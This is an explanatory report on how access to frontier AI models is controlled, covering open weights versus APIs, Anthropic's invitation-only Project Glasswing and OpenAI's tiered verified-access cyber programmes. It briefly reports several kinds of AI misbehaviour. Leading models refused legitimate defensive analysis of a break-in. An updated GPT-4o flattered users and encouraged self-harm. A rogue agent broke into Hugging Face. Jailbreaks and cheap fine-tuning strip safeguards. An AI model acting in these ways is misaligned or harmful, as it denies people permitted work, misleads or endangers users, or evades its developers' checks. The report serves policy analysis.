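# Who may use frontier AI models: competing schemes for controlling access to weights and APIs

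## How access to an AI model is controlled

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Access controls are the rules and checks that determine who may use them, in what form and on what conditions. For years, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Z.ai in China mostly decided this alone for their own products. In 2026, several competing schemes were in use at the same time. Some developers gave access to selected organisations by invitation, some checked their customers' identities, and some published their models for anyone to download. Governments reviewed models before release and applied export controls to them, and copyright holders asked for their own terms. What each scheme can enforce depends first on whether users receive the model itself or only a connection to it.

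### Weights and APIs

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies the weights as the component that matters most for governance, because anyone who has them can run the model, fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and pass it on.

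A user who reaches the model through an API (application programming interface) does not receive its weights. The user's program sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and the answer comes back. Chat products such as ChatGPT work the same way behind a web page. A closed model is available only through such interfaces, while an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Many people call open-weight models "open-source", but this usually overstates how open they are, since most of their developers withhold the training data or the full code.

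*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares API access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Because every request passes through computers the developer controls, it can require a login, monitor what people ask for, limit the number of requests and block users who break the rules. It can also replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way because it published the model's weights. People download that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A site can stop offering a file, but nobody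 can reliably stop existing copies from circulating.

Publishing a model's weights also removes much of the protection that its developer built around it. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and users who run the model themselves can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning removes them cheaply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an intergovernmental survey of the research, fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse the techniques meant to make open-weight models resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders attack them, and that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, since fine-tuning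 cannot easily restore knowledge that the model never acquired. But a model trained without material on biological weapons could still answer questions about them if a user supplied a textbook or a scientific paper.

An API is an imperfect barrier. Users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and some have used a developer's fine-tuning service to override the model's refusals. The developer sees the requests but often knows little about what customers do with the answers. It also loses control of the model if someone steals the weights. Still, a developer that discovers a problem with a model behind an API can respond the same day.

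### Dual use

In computer security, harmful and harmless requests often look identical, so filters can't reliably separate them and there is more reason to ask who the user is. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters and never checks whether the input is longer. Someone who notices this can add the missing check or, with some skill, send a longer input that makes the program run commands of their choosing. Finding the flaw takes the same work in either case, so a model that helps people fix such flaws also helps people exploit them, which makes it a dual-use technology.

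Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, shows how closely defensive and offensive uses are linked. Z.ai had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026), and it presented the result as a benefit to defenders. Its GLM models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. The same training made the model better at attack. According to the developer's own scores, listed in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model rose from its predecessor's 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

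Refusing all such work also has drawbacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by a rogue AI agent built with OpenAI technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) reports that the company used the older GLM-5.2 to analyse the data. The leading US models had refused the task because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times. The episode supports the conclusion that a safeguard that judges only the content of a request will turn away some legitimate users. It does not establish the broader claim, made by experts quoted in the Global Times article, that openness is generally the better path. A developer who wants to keep the safeguard and still help these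 users has to find out who is asking.

### From staff-only use to open weights

Developers therefore have more than two options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them on a scale from fully closed to fully open, where each step toward openness makes outside research easier and control harder. The version below adds the checks on users that have become common since then.

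| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Outsiders: nothing. Employees: query, fine-tune, inspect and copy, as their jobs require | Everything, including whether the public knows that the model exists |
| Invited partners | Query; sometimes fine-tune or inspect, under contract | Who enters, for what purpose and for how long; monitoring and withdrawal while the weights stay in-house |
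| Verified users | Query, often with fewer refusals than the general public meets | Identity checks, monitoring, limits on use, suspension |
| General API | Query; sometimes fine-tune through the interface; no copying of weights | Filters, monitoring, limits on use, suspension, replacement of the model |
| Gated download | Query, fine-tune, inspect and copy | Who receives the file first, and on what licence |
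| Open weights | Query, fine-tune, inspect and copy, with no approval needed | Licence terms, and whatever the developer built in before release |

Under the most restrictive form of access, the public may see only what the developer chooses to show. Google announced its image generator Imagen with selected pictures, from which outsiders could learn little about what else it could produce. With invitation-only access, the developer lets only a few organisations use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. With verified access, anyone who passes a check can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

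With a general API, the developer can control what a model is used for as well as who uses it. OpenAI did this early with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged others case by case (writing social media posts).

Gated download is the least stable arrangement in the table. The developer chooses who receives the weights, but each recipient can easily forward the file. Solaiman says the gate is unreliable as a technical mechanism but still hinders casual sharing. Leaks can also make weights public earlier than the developer planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

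Hardware requirements and licences still restrict the use of open-weight models, but only partly. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal. In practice, the download is therefore most useful to companies, laboratories and well-funded attackers, although others can rent the model from whoever hosts it. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly still used the models for Chinese military purposes.

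A single scale of access obscures the difference between who gets access and what they get. An invited laboratory may hold a full copy of a model that paying customers can only query. Outside researchers studying the same closed model also have different levels of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only answers, from grey-box access, which adds some internal data or the ability to fine-tune, and white-box access, which includes the weights.

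### How the idea developed

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in stages in 2019, with the language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abuse. So it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February, the next two in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, four universities and research centres studied the larger versions, either with a copy of the model under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's monitoring found minimal evidence of misuse. That monitoring covered public forums, where skilled criminals and state agencies are unlikely to discuss their plans, so the experiment doesn't settle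 whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary. It did show that a delay can be short-lived, because students rebuilt the model from the published description and one group released its copy, partly to prove that it could.

Shevlane objected to staged release because a small model is worse at everything, so withholding the large one blocks good uses along with bad ones. He found the same fault in the release of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot for any purpose until they found a substitute for the code, after which they had full use of it. He proposed structured access instead, in which the developer keeps the weights and regulates how users interact with the model. One set of controls governs use, and another is meant to stop users from modifying or reproducing the model. GPT-3,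 which OpenAI offered through an API, meets his standard for structured access, but GPT-2 does not.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, called for a research field devoted to model access because choosing how to provide it had become complicated. They complained that the debate relied largely on theoretical risks and benefits, with little evidence about what each kind of access lets people do. They were also wary of the common description of access as a spectrum, because it suggests that risk and usefulness rise evenly with each step towards openness, which nobody has shown.

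### Four questions for comparing schemes

Kembery and colleagues break an access decision into three parts: which groups get access, to which parts of a model, and with what permissions. To compare whole schemes, it helps to ask who decides, what test they apply, what the user receives, how access ends, and how a rejected user can appeal.

Who decides is the most contested of the four. Shevlane acknowledged the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replied that governments could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, and that open release does not distribute power the way its defenders suppose, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. The second point is a good one, but somebody would still have to set up the system of government rules. Z.ai made its own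 decision about access to GLM-5.3. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing theirs after an unflattering report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would put regulators in charge of the tiers.

Access to a model can depend on a capability score, a customer's identity, nationality or a signed contract, and the right threshold depends on the form of access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced group could make of it through fine-tuning, so a capability that is acceptable behind an API may be unacceptable in a download. The framework, some of whose contributors work at Z.ai, cites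 the GLM-5.3 release as a good example. The condition for that release was two extra weeks of safety evaluation. This is short compared with GPT-2's nine-month staged release, and at the low end of the weeks, months or years that Solaiman thinks substantial research on a staged release requires.

Z.ai widened access to GLM-5.3 within a fortnight. It first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and on 28 August published the weights on Hugging Face. The licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, it requires a security review only for institutions with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars that want to offer the model to others as a service.

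The forms of access differ most in how easily they can be withdrawn. An API provider can cut off a customer at once, which is useful against an attacker but alarming for a hospital or software firm that has built its work around the model. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for extending, reversing and refusing access, and governments to consider how to help those who lose it. A developer cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. Z.ai conceded before releasing GLM-5.3 that it would have no control over how people modify or use the model. If a developer finds after publication that a model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider community of hosts and users.

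## Project Glasswing: access by invitation

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it invited selected organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch text, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the scheme is named after a butterfly with transparent wings. Partners send requests to the model through Anthropic or a cloud company and never hold its weights.

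### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic considered the model too good at attacking software to release without stronger safeguards, which it had not yet built. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested the model for Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), they write that they were most worried by its ability to turn the complex flaws it found into exploits, or working attacks on those flaws, and to build these into a complete attack.

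*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for security flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its ideas. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked the reports and filtered out trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

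Another flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, shows how subtle the findings could be. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 marks a part not yet assigned to a slice. Real videos use only a handful of slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. Counting starts at zero, so the last slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats unassigned parts of the picture as belonging to that slice and writes data outside the reserved memory. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Even so, Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from the flaw.

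Mythos Preview differed most clearly from earlier models in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave two models flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits overnight and had working ones by morning. Unlike Z.ai with GLM-5.3, Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models will gain it too.

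Outsiders could check little of this at launch. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic hashes of the reports, digital fingerprints that let anyone confirm later that a report has not changed.

### Outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus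 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend on that index (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months). Epoch found the evidence on its ability to find flaws much less clear. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, had already scanned their code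 with several AI tools. Of the five issues Mythos Preview reported to them, only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier went further and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI was less dismissive because Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves human reviewers time. The outside evidence therefore gives more support to Anthropic's reason for withholding the model, its skill at writing exploits, than to the idea that partners could find flaws that nobody else could.

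### Terms of membership

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security vendors (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover most of the members' early use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the findings.

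Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. In return, they were to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

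The first agreements kept partners' findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). In May, Anthropic told partners that they could reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including regulators and open-source maintainers, if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality (The Star, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). This is plausible, since companies have good reason to hide unfixed flaws, but for about five weeks the confidentiality also kept useful methods from organisations that Anthropic had not invited.

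Anthropic described the kind of member it wanted but published no procedure for choosing among candidates. In April the criterion was a role in building or maintaining critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also cited potential harm, estimating that for most of the new members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list. In neither announcement did Anthropic explain how it made its estimates, how it ranked candidates or how a rejected organisation could appeal, and most members remained unnamed. Only open-source maintainers could apply through a public route. Glasswing therefore only partly met Kembery and colleagues' call for published criteria.

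### What partners found and what developers fixed

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say who had rated the severity of the 10,000 flaws or how many the partners had fixed.

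In Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the same share holds for the rest of the 6,202, the search found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

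Anthropic had reported far fewer serious flaws to open-source maintainers, an estimated 530, of which 75 had been fixed. Partners found most of the 10,000 flaws in their own products, so the two figures are not comparable. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes on the same day, counting flaws of every severity. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports across 680 projects and 629 fixes, with both totals including flaws that other Claude models had found. Only 12% of reported flaws had been fixed, up from 6%.

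Schneier found the low number of fixes strange and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. In May, Anthropic explained the low number by saying that maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its details become public, that some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The November share also includes many recent reports, but by then the 90-day period could no longer explain most of the gap. Overload is the more convincing explanation. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws.

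In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who writes for the security company VulnCheck, questioned the severity ratings as well. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rating the same flaws put 51.3% in those categories. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Some of his doubts proved justified. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) records that the company lowered three of its totals in November, largely because many reported findings were duplicates. The dashboard's share of "true positives" also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. The totals are therefore good evidence that the model finds many real bugs, but weaker evidence of how many are dangerous.

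### Expansion to about 200 organisations

Anthropic first tried to expand the programme in the spring. The US government objected to adding about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

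On 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Others were vendors whose code many organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of organisations in India joined without disclosing their names.

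### The case for a head start

Anthropic's argument for selective access is mainly about timing. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and some might release theirs without effective safeguards. Attackers would then find and exploit flaws much more easily. Withholding one model could not prevent this, so Anthropic wanted defenders to use the time to fix the most important software. A general release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Anthropic started with widely used software because one fix there can protect everyone who installs the update.

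Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When security researchers began using fuzzers, people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did benefit, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, because developers can use them to remove flaws before publishing new code. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

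The head start helps only if developers fix flaws before it ends and users then install the fixes. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that developers had fixed but many users had not yet patched. Companies that repair their own products are in the best position. For example, Palo Alto Networks' latest release as of May had more than five times as many patches as usual. Open-source projects, which depend more on volunteers, had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws by November. Competitors were also catching up, and Z.ai published the weights of its security-trained GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began. The head start was probably too short for much of the software that most needed it.

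### Objections to a private gatekeeper

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete for access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was vetting security professionals for a less restricted model. Selective access also let both companies earn money from models they considered too risky to sell freely. Early access is a particular concern with security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, because it could give them an advantage over competitors as well as help them protect their customers.

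The harm to excluded organisations depends on what software they run. A hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, if it installs the update. It gains nothing for software that it wrote itself or bought from a small supplier that was also excluded. The same holds for whole countries, as the programme covers more than 15, still a small minority of the world's total. Anthropic was open about its geopolitical preference, arguing in its launch text that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

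Anthropic agreed that the programme was too small. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and said it intended to reach many more countries. It also said that its publicly available models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that customers had used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This is a good answer to concerns about the programme's size for organisations that can pay for the models and have staff to make the repairs. It also weakens the claim that invited companies had an overwhelming advantage.

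In August, Anthropic found a way to offer some of the model's benefits without direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how security companies would build the newer model, Mythos 5, into their products. Their customers receive only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, and cannot ask the model for an exploit. Business customers could also scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Anthropic's product Claude Security. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

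These measures reduce the harm of exclusion, but they leave Anthropic in charge of who gets access. At launch, the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic was still running admissions, with the US government involved in the most sensitive decisions.

### From invitation to application

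On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security professionals fewer refusals on Opus and Sonnet models. It now also covers Mythos models and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as follows.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
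| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences; writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a new applicant. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Many organisations that want to find and fix flaws in their own software, as Glasswing members did in April, would now belong in Defense Access.

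Anthropic also published much of what it had left out in the spring. The security requirements for the top tier include phishing-resistant logins, background checks, and managed devices with malware protection. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may refuse an applicant if it cannot verify the organisation, or if it fears that someone could divert the model's capabilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

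Individual researchers on a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos models for defensive work, six months after Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to invited organisations. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

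## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verified identity

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, took applications from the start. It began two months before Project Glasswing and relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who a customer is and what they want an account for. OpenAI uses them to decide who may get more help with security work from its models. Approved users work through the same API and apps as everyone else and never receive the weights, but the models refuse fewer of their requests. Those who pass stricter checks can also use models that OpenAI withholds from the public. This is tiered access, in which stronger checks unlock more capability or fewer refusals.

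In spring 2025, before Trusted Access, OpenAI began to verify organisations that wanted to use its newest models through the API. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, developers would probably have to show photo ID from a permitted country, and one likely purpose was to block malicious developers. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check was simple but verified organisations rather than individual users. Trusted Access added checks on individuals and questions about what applicants planned to do.

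### From pilot to Daybreak

The pilot began on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Automated classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older model with weaker security skills. They sometimes rerouted harmless work too, and users who verified their identity could return to the stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, the company hoped that very few users would need to join the pilot.

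On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this version of GPT-5.4 refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

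OpenAI presented the expansion as an alternative to Anthropic's short list of invited partners. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that criminals can already do harm with mid-tier models and will adopt whatever becomes available, so limiting the best tools to a few partners mostly holds back defenders.

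GPT-5.5 followed in late April. GPT-5.5-Cyber came on 7 May, at first as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The full release came in June (Mascellino, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, 2026). By then the model was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security programme, which had launched in May (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026).

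In August, OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to the upper tier. OpenAI built this model on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it first previewed to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). This time OpenAI trained the security model to be more skilled as well as to refuse fewer requests.

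GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, was a much larger step. It wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research set-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", one level above High. In describing the general model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that a model at this level, given the right tools, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of customers at first, fearing misuse, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). The top tier, which had begun as a way to reduce refusals, now also controlled access to a much more dangerous model.

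### How applicants get in

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. They must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI describes the remaining steps as follows:

1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords and emailed or texted codes with at least two stronger sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device whose secret code nobody can copy.
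2. The applicant saves recovery keys and signs in again.
3. The applicant verifies their identity. This includes a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
4. The applicant chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak and then checks the result.

Finishing every step does not guarantee approval. Existing members also had to meet the security requirements by 1 October or lose access. Under these requirements, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

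Companies used to apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They can now apply inside OpenAI's products. Any employee may start the application, but an administrator must submit it. OpenAI asks about the organisation, its main contact, its existing relationship with OpenAI and its planned use. The organisation must also accept legal terms. Governments use a separate form.

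After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular employees or API projects, and in the current apps the user must also turn it on before making a request. Daybreak Red requires a second approval, with stronger verification and access controls. GPT-6 Cyber requires a third approval, and OpenAI accepts API requests for that model only from network addresses on an approved list.

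### What each tier unlocks

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered the following levels of access.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General users | General models with the usual safeguards | Secure coding, code review, patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on several general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that a fix works |
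| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, writing exploits, advanced research |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's most capable security model | The most advanced authorised research |

The difference between Blue and Red is very large for high-risk work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The test uses requests that Blue is not meant to cover, so it does not show how much Blue helps with routine defence. The 57.3% result helps explain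 why researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber still complained of refusals.

A model that refuses less does not always do better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, in which models must find a flaw and write a useful report about it. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue.

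### How the tiers answer the same request

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with two linked requests. In the first, a user names a publicly documented flaw in widely used web software and asks for a working demonstration of an attack, with instructions. A defender might want this to confirm that a fix works. For a user with default access, the system either flags the chat as a possible security risk or declines to write the attack and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions.

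With trusted access, the same GPT-5.5 model does what the user asked. It builds a deliberately vulnerable practice server, writes the demonstration and documents both.

The user then asks to try the attack on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help the user check systems their organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test and confirms on a practice server that the attack works.

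The second request doesn't show that the user has permission to test that address. A penetration tester with a signed contract could send the same words as a criminal. GPT-5.5-Cyber's more permissive answer therefore depends on checks OpenAI made earlier and on the user's promise to stay within the approved work.

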